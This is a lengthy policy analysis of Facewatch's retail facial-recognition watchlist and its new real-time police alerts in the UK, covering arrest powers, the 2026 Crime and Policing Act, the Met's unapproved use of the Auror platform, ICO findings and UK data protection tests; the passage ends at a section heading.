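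Scottish officers can arrest someone without a warrant if they reasonably suspect that he has committed an offence or is committing one. Unlike English officers, they have no general power to arrest someone because he is about to commit one. This considerably limits what they can do with an alert meant to bring them to a shop before anything happens. Scottish Grocer's *Facewatch to launch real-time police alert capability* reported the June announcement to shopkeepers in Scotland, but Facewatch has not publicly named a Scottish force that would respond.

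### What the Crime and Policing Act 2026 changed

The Act created a specific offence of assaulting a retail worker in England and Wales, with a maximum of six months in prison. Common assault already carried six months, so the new offence does little to raise the maximum penalty for a minor assault. Since 2022, courts had also had to treat an attack on someone serving the public as more serious. The new offence lets police and courts count attacks on shop workers separately, and it comes with a presumption that the court will make a criminal behaviour order against the offender.

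That presumption may be the Act's most important effect on police alerts. More convicted attackers should receive orders barring them from particular shops, and such an order works only if somebody notices when they return. Facewatch could detect their return, but it would need to know about the orders, and it has not said that courts or police would tell it.

Scotland has had its own offence since 2021. It covers threatening or abusing retail workers as well as assaulting them, and carries a maximum sentence of 12 months.

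The £200 rule, which dated from 2014, made theft from a shop of goods worth £200 or less a summary offence, tried by magistrates unless an adult defendant chose a Crown Court trial. It cut the maximum sentence from seven years to six months, and prosecutors generally had six months from the theft to start a case. The 2026 Act removed the rule, so a £20 theft is once again ordinary theft. The end of the six-month limit could make older case files more useful, since Facewatch keeps most watchlist entries for up to a year.

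Low-value shop theft remained a crime under the threshold, so Asian Trader misdescribed the law when it wrote, in its report of Facewatch's announcement, that the threshold had "effectively decriminalised" it. Police could still arrest someone for stealing a £5 sandwich, and a court could send them to prison. The 2014 legislation preserved the arrest powers that apply to more serious offences. If police charged someone with several small thefts at once, they added up the values, so five thefts of £50 exceeded the limit.

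The claim is easier to defend as a description of what shopkeepers experienced. Young (2026) reported in *Met's CCTV reporting platform quadruples shoplifting charge rate* that only 7.3% of shoplifting cases in the Metropolitan Police's pilot boroughs had led to a charge or caution before the force introduced a new way for shops to send it footage. The rate then rose to 29.4%. The figures cover all shoplifting, not just thefts under £200. But such a large rise alongside better handling of evidence suggests that the threshold was not the only reason, and perhaps not the main one, why so few thieves faced consequences, and repealing it will not by itself make officers attend.

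### The objections and the replies

Charlie Whelton of Liberty is right that entering a shop is not ordinarily a crime, whatever someone has done before. It is a crime if a court has barred the person from the shop, or if a banned person enters to steal, but Facewatch has not limited its alerts to these cases.

Facewatch replies that some repeat offenders threaten staff with weapons, and retailers say they cannot rely on the police to deal with incidents afterwards. A 2025 article in Forecourt Trader reported that the British Retail Consortium, the retailers' trade body, had counted 2,000 incidents of abuse a day, and that police often failed to investigate such crimes. Usdaw, the shop workers' union, campaigned for years for a specific offence of assaulting its members, though supporting that law does not mean supporting facial recognition.

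The reply is persuasive for a man who recently threatened a cashier, but much less so for one who steals cheese. If the cashier saw the first man come back, few people would blame her for dialling 999 before he did anything, and an alert would do much the same for a colleague who had never met him. The thief is a nuisance and costs the shop money, but his arrival endangers nobody, and officers would usually have no power to do more than talk to him. Liberty's objection would be much weaker if Facewatch limited police alerts to people who had recently been violent or had been barred by a court.

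Sarah Lasoye of the Open Rights Group saw a "dangerous escalation" in the speed of such encounters. Biometric Update reported that she also told the Guardian the technology was "entrenching a climate of surveillance across public life", and argued that it criminalises working-class communities without dealing with the causes of retail crime.

Her point about escalation holds even if officers take many minutes to arrive. A guard who gets an alert can watch and wait, but two officers who have driven across town to find a violent offender are likely to approach the man who was flagged. If he is the wrong man, or the accusation was false, he has to explain himself to people who can arrest him.

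Police who favour sharing information quickly argue that it helps them understand what is happening. Chief Inspector Paul Hogben said the Essex app lets the force share "real-time intelligence" with businesses and see emerging problems. Gavin Stephens, speaking as chairman of the NPCC, made a stronger claim, that facial recognition would do more against petty crime than extra patrols, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, not more officers, will cut petty crime*. But he was talking about retrospective searches to identify suspects, so his argument supports sending police good pictures after a theft and gives little support to an alert that needs a patrol nearby. Hogben, Stephens and Facewatch do not answer Lasoye's point about causes.

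Big Brother Watch has criticised both flows. In July it accused police of "inserting themselves into this cowboy operation", meaning a secret blacklist compiled by businesses and security guards, The Next Web reported. In November its director, Silkie Carlo, called Facewatch Live "cowboy policing". She said the company's business "trashes vital principles of the right to a fair trial" because people can end up on a list, and have their photographs sent to police, with no chance to defend themselves. She also pointed to officers' misuse of a similar platform at the Metropolitan Police, which had used Auror. She accepted that shoplifting "needs law enforcement".

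The fair trial argument is stronger against the watchlist than against the case files. A shop that believes someone has stolen from it is entitled to give the police its evidence. If the police pursue the case, the suspect can answer the accusation, which people on the watchlist usually cannot do. The greater risk comes from files the police never pursue, because the person pictured may not learn of the accusation and so have no chance to answer it, while the force may still hold his photograph next to the word "theft". Facewatch has not said how long participating forces keep the files or whether they delete those that produce no result.

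Retailers and police mainly cite results from reporting systems other than Facewatch Live. A trial of one such system by the Co-op and police almost doubled the number of retail crime cases solved, according to Retail Times' *Co-op and Police double retail crime cases solved with new reporting system* (2026). Devon and Cornwall Police's *Retail crime reporting to police improves through use of retail crime technology* gives a charge rate 9.4% higher for reports sent through the Auror platform than for those made by phone or on the force's website. The difference could be due to better evidence, or to shops using Auror for cases that were already easier to prove.

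The College of Policing's *Auror*, an entry in its collection of police practices, cites national reports that only 3% to 5% of retail crime is reported to police, and rates the Auror platform as "untested". If the 509,566 shoplifting offences that police recorded in England and Wales in 2025 were 3% to 5% of the total, the total would be between 10 and 17 million. Retailers can reasonably say that a free and simple way to report theft is better than not reporting it. But if Facewatch Live and its rivals raised reporting to just 10%, forces would receive two to three times as many cases and would have to decide which of them to read.

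## How police have used retailers' crime-reporting platforms before

British police were already taking reports and CCTV from shops through a private website, also owned by Facewatch, fifteen years before Facewatch Live. Police chiefs openly supported that service. Much later, hundreds of Metropolitan Police officers used a similar platform, Auror, without their force's approval, and the ICO took action over it in October 2026.

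### Facewatch's first police service

The first trial was in Victoria, central London, with the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police. Jacques (2011), in *Bridging the gap between CCTV and police*, dates the trial to 2010, but Facewatch's publicity mentions a pilot "during 2011", so the trial may have run across both years. By May 2011 a shopping park in Widnes, Cheshire, had joined.

After a theft, a shop there could copy the relevant minutes of CCTV and upload them with a report. Graeme Gerrard, Cheshire's deputy chief constable, said officers could now see the footage early in an investigation, whereas getting hold of it had often been "very difficult and time consuming".

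Officers could also send information back to shops by updating the status of a case and exchanging messages with them, according to Security Buyer's *Facewatch launches revolutionary free Personal Theft Reporting App*, a company announcement from about the end of 2012. The announcement gives the service's coverage as nine police force areas in one paragraph and six major forces in another. Its total of more than 6,000 premises includes those that had only "committed to register", so fewer were sending reports.

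In June 2012 Facewatch added an app, Facewatch ID, which showed the public pictures of people the police wanted to identify. Users entered a postcode, looked through the faces and could send police a name in confidence. Biometric Update's *London Police using Facial Recognition Software Facewatch ID* has a misleading headline, because the app relied on its users to recognise the faces. Surrey Police was the second force to adopt the app, after the Met, and Northamptonshire followed.

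The Association of Chief Police Officers, the forerunner of the NPCC, accredited the reporting service under its Secured by Design scheme. Its president, Sir Hugh Orde, publicly praised the service. Mark Rowley, then an assistant commissioner at the Met and later its commissioner, urged Londoners to download the app. Facewatch published these endorsements with the officers' names and forces, but it now refuses to name any force that accepts its case files.

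### The claimed 73% rise in detections

Facewatch's main evidence for the early service was a 73% rise in the detection rate for low-level crime. (Police count a crime as detected when they have identified a suspect and dealt with the case, for example with a charge or a caution.) Security Buyer's *Online crime reporting system Facewatch now free*, another company announcement, attributes the underlying detection rates, 8.8% compared with 5.1%, to the Met's 2011 pilot. Facewatch elsewhere claimed a 72% rise, probably from the same figures, which give an increase of 72.5%.

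Police therefore solved about four more crimes in every hundred, and more than nine in ten still went unsolved. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases, and a difference of four in every hundred could easily be chance in a pilot with 100 reports, but not in one with several thousand. It is also unclear whether the 5.1% includes thefts that nobody filmed. If it does, the gap may be due more to the pictures than to the website.

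The same announcement claims that each report saved two hours of police time and that CCTV images circulated two weeks sooner. Those savings are easier to believe, because an upload replaces a trip to collect a disc. Jacques also reports that the London trial significantly reduced crime, but gives no figures.

### From reporting thefts to recognising faces

From the start, Facewatch passed pictures between businesses as well as to the police. Its founder, Simon Gordon, wanted "a National low level crime database" and said he aimed to reduce crime "rather than just fill up our prisons with offenders". Shops could make posters of banned or suspected people for their staff.

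A poster works only if a guard remembers the face, but software can compare every visitor with thousands of pictures. Facial recognition was therefore an obvious next step for a company that already had the pictures and wanted to deter thieves. The company probably also wanted something it could charge for, since its basic reporting service was free to businesses and police. A report with a one in eleven chance of a detection would have been hard to charge for, and a warning that a known thief has just come in is easier to sell.

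The arrangements with police also changed. In the early service, a shop made an accusation and the police investigated it. Under the later template agreement that Privacy International found, a force that signed would have supplied faces to a private system as well as taking reports from it.

### Auror at the Metropolitan Police

Auror is a platform on which retailers record incidents, share them and send evidence to the police. One of its modules, "Connect the Dots", uses image matching and suggestions from users to link incidents to the same person. Met officers and staff used Auror from March 2023 to September 2024, although the force had not approved it. They created about 500 accounts and actively used 375, according to *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026).

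Between January and September 2024, police users uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. The information included names, dates of birth and some home addresses. That is about 20 people a month, so many of the active users may have been collecting footage without uploading anything. The count excludes the first ten months of use, so the full number could be higher.

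Two internal security reports revealed the matter. One was about an officer who had recognised suspects in a retailer's CCTV images and uploaded their full names. The other was about officers collecting images through a platform that the force's cybersecurity team had not approved. *Free to use, never approved*, a consultant's account of the case (Heaton, 2026), says the ICO found out only when the Met's data protection officer mentioned it in a conversation about something else.

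Officers put police information into a retailers' system themselves. Muncaster's headline calls this a "data leak", which suggests that an outsider got in. Facewatch could tempt officers to do the same, because many of its watchlist entries have no name. An officer who answers an alert, identifies the person and tells the guard could be giving the shop the missing name.

### What the ICO found and required

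The ICO found four breaches of data protection law. In the first, the Met had shared people's information without their consent when this was not necessary for law enforcement. Police rarely need a suspect's consent, but without it they must be able to show that the sharing is necessary. An officer who recognises a thief needs to record the name in the police case file, but that does not justify giving it to a retailer.

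The Met had also begun high-risk processing without first carrying out a data protection impact assessment, a written examination of the risks. It lacked adequate technical and organisational safeguards, and staff had not followed its procedure for approving outside technology. The fourth breach, which was still going on in October 2026, was that the force could not ensure that its staff used only approved platforms.

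The ICO issued a reprimand, which is a formal criticism, and an enforcement notice, which legally requires an organisation to fix a problem and can lead to a fine if it does not. The notice most likely targets the continuing breach. By then the Met had suspended Auror, completed the missing checks and, in January 2026, brought the platform back with an assessment and a contract in place. Heaton thinks the ICO acted anyway because fixing one platform does not stop officers from signing up to the next.

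The Met replied that officers had been "using the platform in good faith". That is plausible, since shops had evidence on Auror that officers needed. That need explains why individual officers joined, but not why the force failed to notice hundreds of accounts for about 18 months. Heaton adds that the Met had never tested whether its existing controls worked.

It was the force's second enforcement notice in just over two months. Police Professional's *ICO orders MPS to improve data protection after serious disclosure breaches* (2026) reported that the first followed two unlawful disclosures. In one, an officer served unredacted court papers that gave an alleged stalker the victim's new address.

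### Results since the Met approved Auror

The approved version of Auror has brought much better publicity. In August 2026 the Met extended it from six boroughs to fourteen and said it had "quadrupled" the number of shoplifters brought to justice. The Metropolitan Police's *New tech sees Met quadruple number of shoplifters brought to justice* reports a rise in charges and cautions from 7.3% to 29.4%, but it compares reports in the pilot with an earlier average for the whole force, not with earlier figures for the same boroughs.

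A few months earlier, the Metropolitan Police's *Met cracks down on prolific shoplifters with new crime fighting technology* (2026) had reported a smaller improvement from the same pilot, with a success rate of 21.4%, about half as high again as the 14% average. That release counted arrests as successes, but the August one did not. The change of definition could explain why the average fell from 14% to 7.3%, but not why the pilot's rate rose, since the August definition looks stricter. The rate may have risen because slow cases had reached a result by August.

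Both comparisons also favour the platform, because reports through Auror are much more likely to include footage. Only 20% of London shoplifting cases come with CCTV, and when the footage is clear, officers can identify about 80% of suspects. The fair comparison is with other cases that had footage. Large chains also dominated the pilot. Young quotes Andrew Goodacre of the British Independent Retailers Association, who called the technology "largely good news" but said small shops may lack the resources to use it.

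Still, a well-documented report can lead to a conviction. One man whose case began with reports through the platform was sentenced to nine months in prison for stealing more than £4,000 of goods. The court also barred him from every Greggs, BP and Holland & Barrett in England and Wales. The ban gave those shops the right to call the police simply because he had walked in, but only after he had been through a court.

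### Tesco's choice of Auror

Other supermarkets have followed, including Asda, which began installing Auror in all its stores in August 2026 after ten weeks of trials at 30 London branches. The trials helped recover more than £100,000 of products, according to Retail Gazette's *Asda rolls out loss prevention tool across full estate following £100k savings* (2026). That is about £330 per store per week.

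Tesco's plan to use Auror and retrospective facial recognition in 3,000 stores emerged on 30 November. Jucan (2026), in *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume*, a report for the Romanian news site HotNews, described the plan as extending crime-reporting software to all the stores. This is more accurate than Big Brother Watch's statement that Tesco would "adopt" the platform, since Tesco had taken part in the Met's pilot.

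Suppose a man steals razor blades from a Tesco in Croydon on Monday and walks into the Bromley branch on Thursday. With live facial recognition, a guard in Bromley could get an alert while he was still near the door. Retrospective facial recognition gives no warning, but if he steals again, staff can search with his picture afterwards, find Monday's theft and send the police both incidents in one file.

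A woman who merely looks like him is therefore much less likely to be thrown out as she arrives. But she could be harmed later if the software adds his thefts to her record, making a single accusation look like repeated theft. The number of customers at risk depends on which images Tesco searches. Most shoppers are never involved if the software compares only pictures from reported incidents, but if it searches all the stored footage, it has to compute a biometric template for everyone in it. It is not clear which Tesco intends.

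Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch objected to "daily digital ID checks just to go to the supermarket". That description fits live matching better than it fits Tesco's plan. She also warned that such privatised systems are prone to "misuse and abuse", and the Met's unapproved accounts support that warning.

A month after the controversy over its competitor Facewatch, Auror's vice-president Nick McDonnell said the company's work with police was "not about flooding police with automated alerts for potential crime", according to Asian Trader's *Met expands retail crime reporting platform after fourfold rise in shoplifting*. Auror, which supplies Tesco, does sell retailers a product with real-time alerts, called Subject Recognition, so it could provide live matching if Tesco changed its mind.

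### Controls a force would need before accepting Facewatch data

A force should complete an impact assessment and sign a contract before it receives anything from Facewatch. It would need to assess the case files and the police alerts separately, because a file goes to an investigator, while an alert may lead officers to confront someone. The contract should set out who is responsible for the accuracy of a shop's accusation, who must correct it, and how long the police may keep a file that leads to no further action.

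Access should be limited to a small team, with a technical block on everyone else. The force could test the block by asking an officer outside the team to register. Training would be a poor substitute for the block. Enfield Dispatch's *Most Met Police officers yet to complete 'mandatory' training on data protection* (2026) reported in September that most of the force's officers had not completed their mandatory data protection training.

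Information should go only from Facewatch to the police, unless an officer records why a shop needs information in return. A court order barring a man from the premises would be a good reason to give the shop his name and picture, but the police recognising him on the shop's footage would not.

Before anyone's face can trigger a police alert, an officer should read the witness statement, watch any footage, check for a warrant or court order, and set a date when the alert expires. This review would take some time for each person, but it would happen well before the four seconds begin. It would probably have caught the false accusation against Byron Long.

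A watchlist system needs a dedicated process for correcting records. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border watchlist system that went live in October 2024 without one. Border staff could not amend a wrong record and had to contact whoever owned the original data, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). They had no proper channel for doing so, and managers had told them to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it almost impossible to tell whose record was wrong. In ten days staff sent 87 requests to a team that could no longer make the changes. A temporary reporting system came more than a year later.

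An officer who discovered that a Facewatch entry was false would be in a similar position, because Facewatch owns the entry and a shop made the accusation. The force would need a named contact at Facewatch who could suspend an entry the same day. When Facewatch withdrew an accusation, it would have to tell every force that had received it, and each force would have to correct its own copy.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the ICO urged police in August to improve data governance as they introduced facial recognition. A force that receives Facewatch data could start by announcing this. It should then publish how many alerts it received, how many its officers attended, how many led to an arrest and how many concerned the wrong person.

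## Data protection law and the regulator's findings on Facewatch

Even if a police force met all those conditions, Facewatch would still need its own legal justification for scanning shoppers' faces and telling the police about a match. That justification has to come from two general laws that the ICO enforces, the UK GDPR (Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation) and the Data Protection Act 2018. In 2022 the ICO concluded that Facewatch had broken both laws, and a year later it closed the case without a fine or reprimand. It has not published a finding on the police alert.

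### The tests, in order

If 1,000 people walk into a shop in a day and one is on the watchlist, Facewatch has to justify using all 1,000 faces, because its software computes a biometric template from each. The ICO warns in its facial recognition guidance that scanning large numbers of people to find a few may be harder to justify.

Facewatch first needs a lawful basis, meaning one of the general reasons the law allows for using personal data. It relies on "legitimate interests", which requires it to have a legitimate aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the rights and interests of the people affected do not outweigh that aim. Few people dispute that preventing theft is a legitimate aim. They disagree about whether it justifies scanning the great majority of customers, who are not on the watchlist, and listing someone whose accusation is false or trivial.

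Biometric data needs a further justification, because the UK GDPR prohibits using it to identify people unless an exception applies. Consent would not work, because a shopper who must be scanned to shop has no free choice, and a thief would refuse. Facewatch instead relies on an exception for "substantial public interest", together with a condition in Schedule 1 of the 2018 Act. That condition applies only if the processing is necessary to prevent or detect an unlawful act, asking for consent would defeat that purpose, and the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

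Neither law defines "substantial public interest". The ICO's *Sharing personal data with law enforcement authorities* calls for specific arguments about the practical benefits to the public. In its April 2025 privacy notice, Facewatch describes its public interest only as "the prevention and detection of crime". That covers both the theft of a lipstick and a threat with a knife, though the threat is a much better reason to scan everyone who enters a shop.

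Data about crime also has its own rules, which cover allegations as well as convictions, so a watchlist entry marked "theft" is criminal offence data even if nobody has told the police. The same Schedule 1 condition can justify using it, but for offence data alone the organisation does not have to prove a substantial public interest. A shop that sends the police ordinary CCTV and a witness statement, as with Facewatch Live's case files, therefore faces an easier test than a company that finds the suspect by scanning faces, as with the police alert.

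Whatever the legal basis, the processing must be necessary, proportionate, fair and transparent. Before it starts, a company has to write a data protection impact assessment. It has to consider whether guards, locked cabinets or ordinary CCTV would be enough. It must also tell people what it is doing and avoid harming them unjustifiably. These requirements apply separately, so a clear sign at the door does not justify unnecessary scanning, and a company with a good reason to scan must still make its sign easy to see.

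### What the 2025 Act changed for crime prevention

On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a new lawful basis to the UK GDPR for a short list of "recognised legitimate interests". One of them covers processing that is necessary to detect, investigate or prevent crime, or to catch or prosecute offenders. According to *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026), a briefing by the law firm RPC, an organisation using this basis no longer has to carry out a legitimate interests assessment, which weighs its own interests against other people's. This could help Facewatch, because the ICO's main criticism in 2022 was that Facewatch had failed to strike that balance.

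Under the new legal basis, Facewatch could skip the formal balancing exercise, but it would still have to explain why catching one person justified scanning 999 others. The ICO's guidance on the basis, *Crime condition*, says that using the data must be "more than just useful" and must be a targeted and proportionate way to tackle crime. The separate conditions for biometric and offence data still apply.

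The new basis also covers only crime. If a shop listed someone for "disorder" that broke no criminal law, Facewatch would have to rely on ordinary legitimate interests and carry out the balancing test. Its April 2025 notice relies on the ordinary basis for everything, as it had to at the time, but the company may have switched since.

The Act also made it easier to reuse data to deal with crime. Normally an organisation that collected information for one purpose can use it for another only if the two are compatible, but the law now treats reuse as compatible if it is necessary for dealing with crime. The ICO's *Crime compatibility condition* gives the example of a company that uses its health and safety sign-in record to check whether an employee accused of assault was on site. Critics of Facewatch could once have argued that pictures collected to warn shops were being put to a new use when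 they went to the police. That argument is now much weaker, and it was never strong, because Facewatch collected the pictures to prevent crime.

### Why Facewatch makes itself the controller

If each retailer were the data controller for its own system, a shop in Stratford that wanted to use an accusation made by a shop in Lewisham would need an agreement with that retailer and its own reasons for holding a record of something it had not witnessed. Sharing among 125 retailers could require up to 7,750 agreements, one for each pair. Facewatch replaces these with one agreement per retailer.

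Facewatch also chooses which watchlist entries apply at each shop, so the Stratford retailer never has to hold the whole list. As the controller, Facewatch is responsible for justifying each disclosure, and it can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Being the controller gives it no additional right to share data.

Retailers keep more responsibility than Facewatch's marketing implies. On its compliance page, Facewatch asks them to register with the ICO, sign an information sharing agreement, put up signs and make sure staff follow its rules. Retailers are controllers of the data they enter and use, so they are responsible for false reports and for what their staff do with an alert. Facewatch's legal status will not protect a shop if a manager calls a customer a thief in front of other customers.

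The retailer decides whether and where to install the system, and it benefits from the scanning. The UK GDPR treats organisations that jointly decide why and how to use data as joint controllers, and what they do counts for more than the labels in their contract. A court could therefore find that a retailer shares responsibility for scanning its customers. After the complaint about Byron Long, the ICO asked both B&M and Facewatch for information, which suggests it did not see the matter as Facewatch's responsibility alone.

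### What the ICO found in 2022

The ICO was already sceptical about live facial recognition when it assessed Facewatch. Before publishing its *Information Commissioner's Opinion* in 2021, it had examined 14 deployments and proposals by organisations outside law enforcement, and none of the organisations could fully justify its use of people's data, according to Digital Watch's *UK Information Commissioner issues opinion on live facial recognition in public space*. All of them stopped or decided not to go ahead. Facewatch kept operating, so it was presumably not among them.

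On 9 February 2022 the ICO sent Facewatch its assessment, based on documents the company had supplied. It concluded that Facewatch had failed to balance its own and its subscribers' interests against people's rights and freedoms. The ICO later listed the provisions it had told Facewatch it was breaching:

| Provision | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Lawfulness, fairness and transparency |
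| Article 5(1)(b) | Using data only for the purposes for which it was collected |
| Article 5(1)(e) | Keeping data no longer than necessary |
| Article 6 | Having a lawful basis |
| Article 9 | Biometric and other special category data |
| Article 10 | Criminal offence data |
| Recital 38 | Children's rights |
| Schedule 1, paragraph 10 of the 2018 Act | The condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts |

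SmarterArticles counts "eight findings", but they overlap. If Facewatch did not meet the Schedule 1 condition, it could not satisfy Articles 9 and 10 either, so one failure could account for three rows of the table. Recital 38 is an explanatory passage about children and does not set a rule of its own. The list is still damaging because, in the ICO's view, Facewatch lacked a lawful basis for a system it was already running in shops.

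The ICO has not published the facts behind each finding, but some can be guessed from later changes. Facewatch cut the retention period for most entries from two years to one, which would have at least partly addressed the finding about storage. The ban on listing most under-18s would have done the same for the finding about children.

### The changes and the decision to close the case

Facewatch sent the ICO further information in March and November 2022. The ICO's investigators visited the company, interviewed its staff and found it cooperative. On 28 March 2023, more than 13 months after its assessment, the ICO wrote that "regulatory action is not required". Facewatch's cameras had been running throughout that period.

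Bonner publicly credited Facewatch with appointing a data protection officer, as well as with the new limits on whom shops could list. Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash* reports that an ICO official told the New York Times there were also more signs, fewer alerts and a smaller pool of offenders whose details Facewatch shared. According to the same article, the closing letter listed twelve changes, all of them blacked out.

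When someone requested documents under freedom of information law, Facewatch urged the ICO to release only information about the company that was already public. The ICO agreed to disclose the letter only after removing all the information Facewatch had provided. The rules for listing a member of the public are harder to see as a trade secret than a retailer's commercial details, which might deserve that protection. Because the rules remain hidden, someone on the watchlist over a 39p packet of tablets cannot show that Facewatch has broken a promise to the regulator.

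The unredacted recommendations are routine. The ICO advised Facewatch to audit its policies and to keep its privacy notice, impact assessment and legitimate interests assessment up to date. It also advised Facewatch to look for changes in the "nature, purpose or context" of its processing and consider whether it needed new safeguards. That recommendation matters more now because sending matches to the police would be such a change.

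The ICO also wrote that "we will revisit this matter" if anyone reported further incidents involving Facewatch, and that it might then consider enforcement.

### Two accounts of the same decision

Facewatch announced "ICO Judgement Clears the Way for Facewatch" and said the regulator had found it "fully compliant" with data protection law. It used the headline on banners at trade events, with the ICO's logo underneath. On 16 May 2023 Emma Bate, an ICO legal director, wrote to tell Facewatch that its statements were misleading and that it had no permission to use the logo. Facewatch apologised eleven minutes later and took the material down.

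Bate said the ICO had looked only at certain aspects of the processing "at a moment in time" and "might take a different view to an evolved product or service offering". A few days later, the ICO added a paragraph to Bonner's article saying the decision was not a blanket approval.

By then, Police Professional's *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO* had repeated the claim to police readers and stretched it to cover retailers' use of the technology in general. Biometric Update's *Facewatch facial recognition declared compliant with UK data protection law* had made much the same claim to the industry. A police force considering Facewatch's data should not rely on either article.

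Facewatch's compliance page now accurately quotes Bonner as being satisfied that the company has "a legitimate purpose" for using people's information, but it doesn't mention the breaches the ICO found.

Big Brother Watch (2023) put the breaches first and said they vindicated its complaint. The group called it "deeply disappointing" that the ICO had only given advice. The group's account is closer to the letter than "fully compliant" is, but its order of events is misleading. It says the ICO began investigating after the group complained in July 2022. The ICO had sent Facewatch its findings five months before that, so the complaint cannot have prompted the assessment, though it may have influenced what followed.

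In February 2022 the ICO thought Facewatch was breaking data protection law. By March 2023 it thought the company had done or promised enough to make enforcement unnecessary, but it did not withdraw its earlier findings or certify that every later use of the system would be lawful.

Big Brother Watch also points to Spain, where the regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.52 million for using live facial recognition to look for people whom courts had barred from its shops. That is a much narrower group than the people Facewatch looks for. The case shows how differently regulators can apply similar legislation, but it is a poor guide to what a British court would decide, because the UK has its own Schedule 1 condition for preventing unlawful acts. The ICO accepts that companies can use this condition for biometric data.

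### Guidance, complaints and claims since 2023

The ICO has continued to accept that retailers have a legitimate interest in using facial recognition against crimes such as shoplifting. It told the media so in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*.

On 3 July 2026, three days after Facewatch announced its police alert, the ICO published new advice for small retailers. The ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) presented the advice as a response to shopkeepers who feel that data protection law is not on their side, but warned of "a high bar" for facial recognition in public places. The ICO had consulted retail and small business groups and the National Business Crime Centre. The advice does not discuss live alerts to police and, given the timing, was probably finished before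 Facewatch's announcement.

The ICO's advice, *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, encourages shops to share evidence. They can send the police a short clip of an incident, warn colleagues about a violent customer, and exchange information with other businesses, preferably through a local crime reduction partnership with proper rules. Using facial recognition requires much more, because a business must show that it considered alternatives, reduced the risk of wrongly identifying people, and decided case by case who belongs on the watchlist.

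In the ICO's example of a proportionate warning, a customer becomes violent towards a cashier, and the shopkeeper, Ruth, puts one picture of the customer behind the counter, where only staff can see it. She sets a date to review it, perhaps after three months. Facewatch would keep an entry for a threat of bodily harm for two years and could send alerts to other companies' shops. The example is not a legal limit, and a serious attack might justify a longer warning, but people on the watchlist can use it to ask why Facewatch needs to keep their entries for so much longer.

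The guidance is also hard to reconcile with the sole-controller model, because the ICO tells a business installing facial recognition to carry out its own impact assessment and identify its own lawful basis. Facewatch tells customers that it takes care of compliance "so that you don't need to worry", but a sensible retailer would still do its own assessment.

Long's complaint is the most direct test of the ICO's promise to revisit the Facewatch case, since it is the kind of further incident that the closing letter described. SmarterArticles' account at the end of November 2026 mentions no decision on the complaint. Big Brother Watch also complained in May 2025 about Asda's trial of live facial recognition in five Greater Manchester stores, according to *The Data Brief* from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex. Another company supplied that system, but a ruling on whether such scanning is necessary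 would affect Facewatch too.

A court could go further than the ICO has, because it would not be bound by the ICO's March 2023 decision. Sara's claim over her false match in Manchester has produced no publicly reported judgment. In a case like hers, people can seek compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and a company defending itself would have to explain its safeguards to the court.

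### What could justify an alert before any new offence

The Schedule 1 condition covers preventing an unlawful act as well as detecting one, so the police alert can meet it even if nobody has stolen anything yet. Shop alerts already rely on prevention in this way. It is harder to show that telling the police is necessary.

The case for an alert under data protection law, like the officers' powers, depends on who has walked in. Facewatch would have a good argument for alerts about people wanted on a warrant or barred by a court, provided it had reliable information about the warrant or order. The risk of serious harm may be enough to justify an alert about a man who recently threatened a cashier with a knife. An alert about a habitual thief is much harder to call necessary, because the shop can watch him and ring the police if he steals again.

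Facewatch would also have to show what the police alert adds to the shop alert, because the guard already knows the man is there and can usually dial 999. The ICO expects organisations to explain how likely their facial recognition is to achieve its aim and how they have measured its effectiveness. Facewatch has published no results for police alerts, so its case still relies on predictions. A trial limited to people whom courts have barred would be the easiest to justify and would produce some evidence.

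Facewatch should complete a new impact assessment before any such trial. If the assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce, the law requires it to consult the ICO before the trial starts. The ICO tells small retailers that they don't need an impact assessment if they are only sharing information with the police. That advice would not cover Facewatch, because it has to scan every customer before it has anything to share.

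Facewatch says the rules on automated decisions do not apply to it because people play a meaningful part, including the guard who compares the customer with the picture. If the system contacted the police before the guard had looked, Facewatch would have to rely on its own analyst for this argument. The ICO requires human input to be active and to have a real influence on the outcome, so an analyst who approved nearly every match in a second or two might not be enough.

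### How much information the police need

Facewatch must send the police enough information to act fairly, but no more than they need. The ICO gives the example of police asking an employer about a suspect's alibi. The employer should hand over the swipe-card records for the period in question, not three years of records and the whole personnel file.

A police alert could therefore include what officers need to find the man and to tell whether the alert is based on a court order or an old accusation. It should not include pictures of other customers, and it usually should not list every shop he has visited.

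Repeated alerts could create such a list anyway. If he set off one a week for a year, a force that kept them all would have 52 records of where he had been. Facewatch tells the public that nobody can use its system to track them, and it deletes its own alert records within days, but that assurance would mean little to him if the police kept copies.

### Whether the person must be told

People generally have a right to know who receives their data. The Data Protection Act 2018 contains an exemption for preventing crime and catching offenders, but it applies only to the extent that telling someone would be likely to prejudice those aims. The ICO's *A guide to the data protection exemptions* adds that organisations must consider the exemption case by case and should not use it routinely.

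Facewatch could hardly use the exemption to avoid telling shoppers in general that some matches go to the police, since it has already announced this in a press release. It should also say so on its signs and in its privacy notice.

Telling a particular man that an alert has just gone out is different, because he might run away before officers arrive. The exemption would probably cover not telling him at that point. Continuing to withhold the information would be harder to defend once officers had spoken to him, since he would already know that something had prompted them to come.

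The man who has never been told he is in the most serious category falls between those two cases. If the aim is to prevent crime, a letter telling him to stay away could achieve it without a police alert, at least where Facewatch has his name and address. Facewatch might argue that a warning would encourage him to hide his face, but it would need a more specific reason for not telling him, such as an active investigation.

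Big Brother Watch objects that Facewatch Live can send people's photographs to police without those people knowing, but the law does not normally require a shop to warn a suspect when it reports a theft.

### Which rules bind the police

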